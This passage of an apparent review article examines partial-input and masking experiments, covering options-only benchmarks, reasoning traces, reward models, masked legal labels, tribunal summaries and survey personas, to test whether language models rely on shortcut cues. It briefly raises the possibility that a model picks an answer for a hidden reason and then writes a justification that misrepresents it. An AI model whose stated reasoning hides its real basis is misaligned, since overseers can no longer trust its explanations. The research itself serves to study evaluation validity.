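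Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full input, and in 15 of 36 when they saw only the options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy only slightly. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option for six of the models lowered accuracy by at most five points, so the models' success didn't depend on being forced to choose an answer.

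On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored nearly as well without the question as with it. Their full-input scores could therefore have come almost entirely from the options, although the test can't show that they did. The gap between the two scores widened when the same models reasoned before answering, which suggests that they then used the question more.

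### Strategies in the reasoning traces

Unlike a simple classifier, a model that reasons before answering leaves a written trace. Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces from the options-only test on ARC, produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3, and found five strategies. A second researcher labelled 20 traces independently, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
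| Recalling facts | One option, about needing energy to survive, is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Rabbits don't eat mice, so an option that implies it must be wrong |
| Finding patterns among the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The question is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

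The researchers consider only shallow cues clearly problematic, because the other strategies draw on knowledge or reasoning that a test might reasonably measure. On ARC, traces that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer compared with traces that did not, holding use of the other strategies constant. On MMLU, no strategy predicted whether the answer was right.

Among the traces that guessed the missing question, the guess matched the original question's meaning far more often when the trace ended in the right answer (83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU) than when it ended in a wrong one (9% and 13%). Traces that attempted a guess were right about as often as those that didn't. The match percentages cover only traces that contain a guess, so they don't mean that models can recover 83% of missing questions.

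It is debatable whether reconstructing the question counts as using content. To choose trees from the list of resources, a model must know which resources are renewable, which is what the test is meant to measure. It must also know what science teachers tend to ask, which is knowledge about tests. A high score reached this way is some evidence of knowledge, but not of the ability to read a question.

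All of this assumes that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- Models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, far more often than chance would predict.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
- The researchers edited the options of 42 questions, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the edit.

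The first two checks show that traces are consistent with answers, but a model that chose an option for a hidden reason and then wrote a justification would pass both. The third is more informative because it changes the input. However, a banana among scientific statements is hard to overlook, and a model might still use a subtle difference in length or style without mentioning it. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence". They also could not rule out that models had seen the questions in training. None of the guessed questions repeated an original word for word, but a model could paraphrase a question it remembered.

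Editing the options can test what a model's reasoning trace suggests about how it chose. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine and wrote in its trace that the other items belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, and the model chose the glass bottle. This is only one example, but the change in answer supports the explanation in the trace without assuming that the trace is accurate.

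### Memory or inference

Models released in 2026 can also reconstruct some hidden questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each missing question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%. The judge seems reliable, because it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs.

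A model might reconstruct a question from memory or from distinctive options, and this experiment can't separate the two. When the models later answered the full questions, they were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the ones they had reconstructed. Memory would produce this difference, but so would options that reveal the question and make it easy to answer.

There is better evidence that memory does not account for most of the models' scores. Each model answered between 56% and 71% of the questions correctly despite being unable to reconstruct them. Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. On average, the larger model's reconstruction rate was 6.5 points lower than usual on the questions that only it answered correctly, so memory probably doesn't explain the larger models' lead. However, failing to reconstruct a question doesn't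 prove that the model had never seen it.

The same study also ran the opposite test, keeping the question and removing the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The options evidently help a great deal, but this doesn't show that they are a shortcut, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one.

### How common such questions are

A model that sees only the answer options may infer the question and then answer it, in which case options-only accuracy overstates how many questions are flawed. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *BenchMarker*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options from twelve benchmarks and took a majority vote. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models picked the right answer and their guess at the question did not match the original.

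Using an automatic judge to identify shortcuts changed the results most for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The models could answer 83% of its items from the options, but the judge counted only 6% as having a shortcut. The share with a shortcut was 12% for MMLU, 23% for SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations, and 31% for HellaSwag. The judge matched human labels 82% of the time.

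These rates could be too high, because a lucky guess counts as a shortcut under this definition. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right on about 16% of items, so luck alone could produce a rate like MMLU's. The rates could also be too low, because a model that has memorised an item may reproduce its question, and the item then counts as unproblematic. *BenchMarker* found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so some of the large drop for that benchmark may be due to memorisation.

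These shortcuts seem to matter little for comparing models. Ten models kept the same ranking after Balepur and colleagues removed the flagged items. With the full question, the models were also no more accurate on flagged items than on the rest. We would expect them to be more accurate on flagged items if they relied heavily on shortcuts, though those items may be harder in other ways.

Benchmark makers can also try to remove the cues. According to *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the makers of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, filtered out questions that a text-only model could answer. Another approach is to write better wrong options, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes for 197 legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 38.6% of them correctly without seeing the question, possibly because the wrong options did not sound like real law. The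 researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law. Accuracy without the question dropped to 16.8%, while accuracy with it fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

A score of 16.8% is well below chance, so the options still contain a cue, which now points away from the right answer. On these figures, the paper overstates how useful that cue is when it treats the new set as just as exploitable as the old one because someone could do the opposite of what the model suggests. Avoiding the model's choice and picking one of the other three options at random would be right 27.7% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The set would be as easy to exploit as before only if there were a more detailed pattern, such as the model consistently ranking the right answer last.

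Having a language model write the wrong options can make the right answer easier to guess without the question. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them for 113 of the legal questions, it answered 38.1% correctly without seeing the question, compared with 27.4% for the human-written versions. The samples are small, so the difference may be partly chance, but the paper sensibly advises against using a model from a family that the benchmark will test. By contrast, *SciCustom* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22%, close to chance, on generated science questions when it saw the options and a simplified question but not the scientific context. A score near chance doesn't rule out cues that work only in combination with the missing part, as with the exclusive-or of two symbols.

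### Whether models use the question when they have it

An options-only test measures whether the options alone are enough for a model to answer correctly. To find out whether a model relies on the options, researchers have to give it the question as well. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did this with the items from their trace analysis, they still found some shallow cues in the traces. The model usually used these to check its answer after it had solved the problem.

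A stronger test uses pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. In Balepur and Rudinger (2024), *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, both questions in a pair might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both and is right exactly half the time. Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so the researchers searched six existing datasets for pairs of questions in which each one's right answer was a wrong option for the other, which produced a set of 820 questions.

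Balepur and Rudinger compared the rankings of twelve models on this set and on the original datasets. A model that ranked high because it relied on the answer options should have dropped on this set. No model dropped markedly, and the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. They concluded that none of the models was a "choices-only cheater". The result shows that no model relied on the options much more than the others. But if all twelve relied on them to a similar degree, all would lose accuracy together and the ranking would stay the same. Comparing accuracy directly would not show whether this happened, because the new questions had only two options instead of up to eight.

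Srikanth and Rudinger avoided this problem by testing whether a model's answers change when the context does. They trained one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on full pairs of premise and hypothesis, which reached 91%. They then chose examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier got right, since these were the most likely to contain cues. For each example, they rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

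In one example, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert, so the label is "contradiction". In the edited premise, she sits on an ox as it carries her through the Sahara, and the label becomes "entailment". The hypothesis is unchanged, so any cue in it still points to the old label, and a model that ignores the premise should nearly always get the edited example wrong.

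The full-input model usually gave the new label after an edit. It did so for 90% of the examples that changed from contradiction to entailment and for 76% to 78% in four of the other five kinds of change, but for only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a model judges whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. On these, the full-input model gave the new label 75% to 76% of the time.

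A model that reads only the hypothesis could not produce these results. The tested model may still rely partly on cues in the hypothesis, since its accuracy averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Some of that gap may come from the edits themselves, because a second researcher who labelled the new examples without seeing the intended labels did not always agree with them. The low figure for neutral examples could mean that cues for "neutral", such as an added purpose or cause, are particularly hard for the model to override, or that the edited premises supported their hypotheses less clearly. There were only 50 examples of each kind of change.

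Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs". A high score is a reason to check whether a model ignores the context, but it doesn't prove that the model does. Their experiment used a small model trained for a single task, but the same reasoning applies to a large model that answers from the options alone.

### Scoring an answer without the problem

The same design works for models that judge answers. A *reward model* gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers use the scores to train language models or to choose the best of several responses. For a mathematics problem x and a solution y, the ideal score is the probability that y is correct given x, so the reward model would seem to need the problem as input.

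Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, sampled 32 solutions for each problem, changed what the reward model saw, and measured how far the score moved in either direction. Removing the problem statement generally moved the score the least. Replacing the problem with an unrelated one had a moderate effect. Keeping the problem but randomly changing its numbers had a large effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Removing all the solution steps and leaving only the final answer also changed scores a great deal.

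They then used four reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks. The two Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a strong mathematics model, and the two Llama-based models chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker general model.

| Reward model | No selection | With the problem | Without the problem | With another problem |
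|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-based, scores outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-based, scores steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

For the smaller Skywork model, removing the problem lowered the score by 0.4 points. That is small next to a score of 66.5, but it is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had added. The Llama-based models lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points and 1.9 of the 8.2 points gained from selection. The Skywork results are noisy. On one benchmark, the larger model did better without the problem, at 41.9% instead of 39.3%. Still, all four models kept most of the gain from selection when the problem was removed.

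Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and do not really understand the problem. The evidence for the first claim is good. An arithmetic error makes a solution wrong whatever the problem was, and a careful human marker could also find many such errors without reading the question.

The second half does not follow, because solutions usually repeat much of the problem, including its numbers and what they stand for, so deleting the problem statement may remove little information. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) even scores responses by how much of the prompt can be recovered from them. A language model guesses the instruction from the response, and the score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. A reward model might recover most of a mathematics problem from its solution in a similar way, as other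 models recover a question from its answer options.

The experiments with altered problems also suggest that reward models use the problem statement. A correct solution to the original problem is usually wrong once the numbers have changed, so a marker who understood the problem would change the score too. For three of the four models, selecting solutions with the wrong problem was about as bad as not selecting at all, and for both Llama-based models it was slightly worse. Changing the problem would have had no effect if the models ignored it, so they evidently compare the solution with the problem when they have both. The comparison could be as shallow as checking that the same numbers appear in each, which the experiment can't distinguish from understanding.

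A more direct test would use solutions with no internal errors that answer a misread version of the problem. Only a reward model that uses the problem statement could reject these. Such solutions may have been rare among those from the strong mathematics model, which would explain why the Skywork models lost so little. The weaker model may have misread problems more often. The Llama-based reward models did lose more, but they differ from the Skywork models in other ways too.

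*RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to this by keeping the responses fixed and changing the request. Each item has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to ask for a different response. For a request about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would be right about half the time when comparing pairs and a quarter of the time when picking the best of four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70%, so its scores do depend on the prompt, but it often ranks another response above the one the prompt asks for.

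## Experiments that mask chosen words

Masking only the suspect words is more selective than deleting a whole question or problem statement, which removes evidence along with any surface cues. Researchers have masked the names of legal categories, telltale phrases in case summaries, personal details in survey profiles, and company names in financial forecasts. A change in the predictions is then easier to explain, as long as the researchers chose the right words and the remaining text doesn't provide the same cues.

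### The procedure

A careful masking experiment has five steps:

1. List the suspect words, including their inflected forms and abbreviations.
2. Replace each of them with a placeholder and leave the rest of the text in place.
3. Check that the cue is gone with a simple keyword search that uses no language model. If the search could find the answer before masking, it should now do no better than the majority baseline.
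4. Run the same model with the same instructions on the same items.
5. Compare the two runs item by item.

The last step matters because the same drop in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose a model predicts 70 of 100 debates correctly, but only 61 after the speakers' names are masked. It may have lost 12 correct predictions and gained 3. If masking made no difference to accuracy, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. But the model may instead have lost 30 correct predictions and gained 21. A split at least that uneven would happen about 26% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

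### Court decisions that contain their own labels

Court registries are a convenient source of labelled documents because they record facts such as the type of court and the form of each decision. But the decisions usually state these facts too. A Polish judgment, for example, has the heading *Wyrok* ("judgment"), so a model can label it correctly by copying the heading. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how much this matters, using decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania.

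The keyword scan in this study searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision for label names and returns the longest one it finds, or the most frequent label if it finds none. It beat the majority baseline on six of the twelve usable tasks. On a Dutch task that involves distinguishing court rulings from the Procurator General's advisory opinions, it was right 96% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. The scan did no better than the baseline on the other six, but not all of those tasks were hard. The language models identified the type of Dutch procedure, one of the six, correctly at least 82% of the time.

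For the six tasks with leaked labels, Ovcharov masked the label names and their inflections, which appeared 6 to 10 times per document on average. After masking, the scan scored near or below the majority baseline on all six. Nine language models classified the same passages with and without the masks.

| Task | Scan accuracy, before and after masking | Median change for the nine models | Largest drop | Models significantly worse | Change for Claude Sonnet 5 |
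|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, form of document | 96.5% → 51.2% | −15.6 | 47.5 | 6 | −0.1 |
| French, type of court | 83.9% → 33.2% | −1.1 | 6.7 | 4 | 0.0 |
| Polish, form of document | 66.5% → 33.2% | −8.3 | 11.6 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Czech, form of document | 56.3% → 45.8% | −15.5 | 26.0 | 8 | −4.2 |
| Lithuanian, type of case | 48.8% → 25.1% | −14.8 | 27.2 | 8 | +0.9 |
| French, form of document | 45.0% → 16.9% | −13.9 | 30.1 | 7 | −0.8 |

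Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. Ovcharov used a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, because 54 tests at that level would produce two or three false positives even if masking had no effect. The largest drop was on the Dutch task, where Qwen3 32B went from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 had only one significant drop, of 4.2 points on the Czech task.

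The masks themselves could cause some of the drop in scores, since masked text is unfamiliar to a model, and Ovcharov did not mask random words for comparison. But the same kind of mask lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points on the French court task, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain drops of 15 points or more on the other tasks.

### Reliance depends on both the model and the task

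The French court task shows again that models don't always rely on a cue, even when it is sufficient. The scan could solve 84% of the task from the court's name, but most models hardly needed the name. Decisions by a supreme court, an appeal court and a local tribunal probably differ in many other ways.

A model can also rely on label names in one task and not in another. Amazon's Nova Pro lost 0.3 points on the Dutch task and 25.2 on the Czech one. The result depends on the combination of model and task, so it would be misleading to describe Nova Pro as a model that uses shortcuts or the Dutch task as one that only tests copying.

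A model that scores like the scan also doesn't necessarily work the same way. On the Polish task, the models scored between 67% and 74%, hardly better than the scan's 66.5%. In an earlier version of the study, Ovcharov took this to mean that the models were just looking up the label. After masking, however, the scan's score fell to 33.2%, while the models still scored between 57% and 71%. Their scores before masking had been low because they struggled to distinguish a judgment from a judgment with reasons.

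High accuracy after masking does not prove that a model understands the law. Every Dutch advisory opinion came from the Procurator General's office, and the office's name was still in the metadata. According to Ovcharov, the models that did well on the masked Dutch task used that name. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 99.9% may therefore show only that it could find a second cue. The score also doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 uses the label names when they are available.

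The decisions are public, so a model might also recognise one from its training data. Ovcharov compared accuracy on older decisions with accuracy on those from 2025 onward. Two models whose training data ended before 2025 showed about the same gap as the others, which is some evidence against memorisation. But this check used unmasked text, which contained the label in half of the tasks. Models might depend more on memory when the label is hidden.

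A model that reliably sorts documents by reading their headings, as a clerk would, could be useful. But the leaked labels are a problem in a benchmark meant to measure legal understanding.

Leaked labels also make models harder to compare. On the Dutch task, all nine models scored between 99.4% and 100% before the labels were masked, and between 52.3% and 99.9% after. Masking also widened the range on the other five tasks. Before masking, Qwen3 235B was significantly better than every other model at identifying the form of French documents, and Mistral Large 3 at identifying the type of Lithuanian case. After masking, Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly better than all the others on both tasks, by 8.8 and 7.1 points. No model had such a lead on the six tasks without leaked labels, so leakage explains only part of the apparent equality between models.

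Some of the drops came from changes in how models formatted their answers. Ovcharov's scoring program read only the first line of each answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote a paragraph when the label names were missing. On the Lithuanian task, its multi-line answers rose from 89 to 226 out of 997, so formatting accounts for part of its 18.7-point drop there. Formatting does not explain its 33.1-point drop on the Dutch task, where only 16 of its 998 masked answers had more than one line.

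Scoring errors can be larger than the effects researchers want to measure. An earlier version of the benchmark marked correctly spelled Czech answers as wrong because its list of labels left out the accents. This lowered accuracy on the Czech task by up to 90 points.

### Giveaway phrases in tribunal cases

Phrases that hint at who won a case are much harder to list than the names of a few legal categories, which complicates the study of UK Employment Tribunal claims by Watson and colleagues. The language model that wrote the case summaries was told to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two human annotators found that the text revealed it for 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

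As described earlier, a classifier given only the 200 suspected giveaway phrases scored nearly as well as one given all 5,000 phrases (a macro-F1 of 56 against 62). Removing the suspected phrases from the full classifier's input lowered its performance only slightly, whether or not it was retrained. Watson and colleagues conclude that such phrases can drive predictions almost entirely on their own, and that the drop at test time shows that models learn to treat them as important.

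The first conclusion fits the figures better than the second. A classifier that always predicted a loss would have a macro-F1 of about 22, if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. The 200 phrases alone therefore provide about 85% of the full classifier's improvement over that baseline. Removing them from the full classifier's input lowers its macro-F1 by only 1.4 points, or about 4% of the improvement.

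Overlapping phrases may explain part of this contrast. The classifier used three-word sequences, so "the claimant failed to" contains both "the claimant failed" and "claimant failed to". If only the second is on the list, removing it leaves most of the giveaway in place. The reliance of 1.4 points then measures how much the classifier depends on those exact 200 phrases, and its reliance on giveaways in general may be greater.

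Most of the models were more accurate on the claims where annotators had found a leak than on the rest, which is further evidence that giveaways helped. The exception was a classifier that used only single words and so could not recognise phrases like "judgment for claimant". This comparison includes leaks that are missing from the list, but the leaky claims may also have been easier for other reasons.

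The list probably contains legitimate evidence as well. The flagged phrase "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, which a worker would name before any hearing. If claims of this type succeed more often, a real forecast could use that fact. The more such phrases the list includes, the more the score of 56 overstates what leakage alone can achieve.

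Experts also struggle to decide which phrases leak the outcome. The two reviewers who checked a sample of DeepSeek's classifications, a law professor and a doctoral student, agreed with each other on only 73% of the phrases. Watson and colleagues argue that the list only needs to contain many strong cues, even if it is imprecise. An imprecise list is reasonable for showing that leakage exists, but not for measuring how much a model relies on it. A useful control would be to repeat all three tests with 200 randomly chosen phrases of similar frequency.

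The three tests used a simple statistical classifier, so they don't show what a large language model would do. DeepSeek predicted outcomes less accurately from the same text, with a macro-F1 of 47 with no examples and 54 with five.

### Which words to mask, and how many

Researchers can also mask everything except the words whose influence they want to measure. Harbison and Goel (2026) did this in *LEX-EC*, where language models predicted from a text whether its author was high or low in each of five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The reference labels came from questionnaires.

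The masked version kept grammatical words such as "the" and "not", words for emotions and ways of thinking, punctuation and emoji. An underscore replaced everything else, including most references to hobbies, jobs and places. This tests sufficiency, meaning whether the remaining text is enough to predict personality.

GPT-5.4-mini predicted the traits poorly even from the full text. Its labels for 2,468 essays correlated with the questionnaire labels at between 0.12 and 0.22, depending on the trait, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Masking lowered the correlation for conscientiousness from 0.22 to 0.12 but left the one for agreeableness at 0.15, so the remaining words were about as useful as the whole essay for judging agreeableness.

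Harbison and Goel also used 226 posts in which students introduced themselves on a course forum. Five models, each with two prompts, gave ten sets of predictions. Predicted extraversion correlated significantly with questionnaire scores in seven sets before masking and in two afterwards. The models may have been using what students said about their social lives and hobbies. Whether that is a surface cue is debatable, since enjoying parties is reasonable evidence of extraversion. Counting significant results before and after masking is weaker evidence than a paired test of the change, because a very small shift can move a correlation across the significance threshold.

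GPT-4o-mini seems to have depended on topics more than its explanations suggest. When Harbison and Goel told it to focus on linguistic evidence, the share of its explanations for extraversion that cited only such evidence rose from 50% to 68%. But with the same prompt, masking the other words lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.06. The unfamiliar underscores may also have contributed to this drop.

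Very short texts are unsuitable for this kind of masking. Facebook posts had an average of only 10 words left, about two of them from the list of psychological words. The few significant correlations in the two sets of predictions that Harbison and Goel tested disappeared after masking, but so little text was left that they could have disappeared whatever the models had relied on.

Masking the topic sometimes improves predictions. In authorship attribution, a program has to work out who wrote a text. If one author in the training data writes only about football and another only about cooking, the program may learn to recognise the topic instead of the author, and will then be wrong when the football writer publishes a recipe. Masking content words forces it to use style, which is more likely to carry over to new topics. But if each author always writes about the same subject, masking removes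 a useful clue. The same masks may remove relevant content in the personality study, because that task, unlike authorship attribution, is not about style.

The size of the masked unit matters too. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on radio transcripts from airports without a control tower, where pilots announce their own positions. The models classified 94 invented scenarios as normal, a warning or a hazard. The researchers masked a random 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in one experiment, and the same percentages of whole radio calls in another.

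The three models generally became less accurate as the researchers masked more text. Accuracy fell gradually when scattered words were missing, perhaps because pilots use standard phrases and repeat their positions. Masking a whole call can remove all trace of where an aircraft was at that moment. Qwen 2.5-7B was particularly sensitive to missing calls, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B lost less accuracy. It is unclear which kind of masking was more harmful overall, because Darrell and colleagues say in a figure caption, but not in the text, that masking whole calls was more harmful at every masking rate.

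Masking a call can also change the correct answer. Accuracy fell most for normal traffic, which the models' instructions defined as traffic with all the required position calls. The instructions also listed missing calls as a reason for a warning. A model that answered "warning" because a call was missing was following its instructions, but was marked wrong. The court study did not have this problem, because hiding a document's heading does not change what kind of document it is.

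When researchers use random masking as a control, it should hide the same unit of text as the suspected cues. If those cues are whole sentences, for example, the control should also hide whole sentences.

### When one cue replaces another

Masking one cue can make a model's reliance on cues look smaller than it is. Suppose debate transcripts give both the speakers' names and their clubs, and either is enough to identify a champion. A model that relies entirely on reputation may do just as well with either the names or the clubs masked, and fail only when both are masked. Claude Sonnet 5's results on the Dutch documents could have a similar explanation.

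In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) looked for this kind of substitution in simulated survey respondents. They gave language models profiles of 14,000 real people from the European Social Survey and asked the models to answer 15 questions as those people. Each profile had 31 attributes, including country, age, health and personal values.

The researchers first estimated how much each attribute contributed to the answers. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the answers from the profiles, then measured how much adding an attribute to different sets of the others improved the fit on average. This average is called the attribute's Shapley value. For GPT-5-mini's answers about worry over climate change, the attribute describing the importance of caring for nature accounted for 70% of the variation that the profiles could predict.

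They then hid the three most important attributes for each question in 1,000 profiles. In one condition they deleted the attributes, and in another they replaced the values with "not recorded". Comparing the two helps separate the effect of losing information from the effect of shortening the prompt. GPT-5-mini also answered again with the full profiles during the same run, so a later change to the model could not explain the difference.

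Hiding the three attributes from GPT-5-mini removed about half of the variation in its answers that the profiles had explained. The answers became more uniform. A few of the remaining attributes became more important, but they made up for only 14% to 19% of the hidden attributes' contribution.

When Suchecki and Florès considered the loss of only the top attribute, the second became the most important in 13 of the 15 questions. This is weak evidence of substitution, because the second attribute would move up even if the model still used the remaining attributes in the same way. The partial recovery is better evidence because it means some attributes contributed more than before.

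GPT-5-mini's answers also varied even when the profile stayed the same. The researchers asked it the same questions about 1,000 profiles three times, and on average 29.5% of pairs of answers to identical prompts differed. So if masking a cue changed 35% of answers, most of those changes could have happened without the masking.

This baseline differs from question to question. Repeated answers differed 52% of the time when the question was whether immigrants make a country better or worse, on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 8% of the time when it was about interest in politics. In the main study, GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of the profiles, so high agreement can come from a model giving nearly everyone the same answer. A masking study that counts changed answers needs a separate repeat-call baseline for each question.

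Random variation is less of a problem for a paired test of accuracy. If masking has no effect, random changes should turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. McNemar's test checks for an imbalance between these two counts, so a large number of balanced changes would not register as a loss of accuracy.

### Cues that nobody listed

All of these experiments depend on someone suspecting the right cue. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate that step with UNMASK, the system that produced their BERT and RoBERTa results mentioned earlier.

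The system starts by showing a language model small batches of training examples without their labels. The model proposes patterns that are common but not needed for the task, and writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any text. A pattern might be that the text contains "never". A second language model checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and the first one corrects the code if necessary. The system then merges patterns that have similar descriptions and apply to many of the same texts.

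Next, the system tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. A pattern must pass a statistical test on one part of the data and again on another, which reduces the risk of selecting a coincidence. In MultiNLI, the word "never" passes easily because it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86. Passing only shows that the cue is in the data, so the system also has to test whether a trained classifier uses it.

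It first looks at examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. If "never" appears in a pair of sentences that do not contradict each other, a classifier that relies on the word should still answer "contradiction" unusually often. Patterns that pass go on to an editing test, in which GPT-4o makes a small change to the text that removes the pattern but keeps the relation between the sentences. The code checks whether the pattern is gone, and a separate model judges whether the meaning is intact. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

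Finally, the system compares the classifier's probability for the suspected label before and after the edit. It counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers that probability by more than a set minimum and the drop is statistically significant. An edited sentence contains no mask, so it should be more familiar to the classifier than a masked one. But a rewrite can change more than the researchers intended, and a language model may wrongly judge that the meaning is intact.

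The usual version of the test also has trouble separating cues that occur together. If a text contains several suspected patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all in one edit. The system then attributes the resulting change to every pattern that disappeared, so a harmless pattern may look like a shortcut because it often appears beside a real one. For a dataset of toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removed one pattern and kept the others. This version separates the cues better, but it could miss that a model relies on two cues if either can replace the other.

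Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to improve the classifiers. They built balanced groups of examples, so that a cue no longer went with a particular label, and applied existing methods for reducing shortcuts to those groups. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test in which sentences share many words but often do not follow from each other. This supports the claim that at least some of the patterns had been misleading the classifiers.

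UNMASK can find single words and combinations of words, such as "always" in the premise with "never" in the hypothesis, so in principle it could detect an exclusive-or pattern that partial-input tests miss. But it can find only combinations that the language model proposes and that can be written as a short piece of code. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the editing tests only on BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than the models in the court study. In preference data used to evaluate reward models, they searched for suspicious patterns but did not test whether a reward model relied on them.

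## Evidence from interviews, speeches and debates

In a conversation, what one person says depends on what the other has said, so deleting one speaker's words leaves some of what they revealed in the other's. Speakers and topics in recordings also correlate with outcomes without anyone planning it. For example, interviewers ask depressed people different questions, and politicians talk more about the issues their party campaigns on.

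### Depression and the interviewer's questions

DAIC-WOZ is a widely used collection of 189 interviews recorded to help detect depression and related conditions. A person in another room controls the animated interviewer, Ellie, by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Participants' scores on a depression questionnaire determine whether they count as "depressed" or "control".

Several research groups had reported high scores on this dataset after giving their models Ellie's prompts as well as the participants' answers, and they argued that the prompts supplied useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts gave the diagnosis away. They trained Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process long documents, and a graph network, which relies more on individual keywords. One version of each model received only the participants' words, and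 another received only Ellie's.

Longformer reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 from the participants' words and 0.84 from Ellie's, and the graph network reached 0.85 and 0.88. There were only 35 evaluation interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The scores correspond to nine errors from the participants' words and five from Ellie's for Longformer, and five and four for the graph network.

Ellie's prompts are informative because they depend on earlier answers. When participants say they have been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asks follow-up questions such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now", which reveal the answer even after researchers have deleted it. In one interview, the graph network used only four of Ellie's questions for its prediction. It did not use "have you been diagnosed with depression", presumably because participants in both groups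 hear that question.

The timing supports this explanation. Ellie mostly asks about past mental health in the second half of the interview, and a Longformer trained on the prompts from that half scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. With only the first half, it scored 0.60.

A past diagnosis is reasonable evidence that someone is depressed now, so a clinician might not call it a surface cue. But a screening tool is most useful for people who have never been diagnosed, and a model that relies on questions about therapy would probably miss them. The model could also fail with an interviewer who follows a different script.

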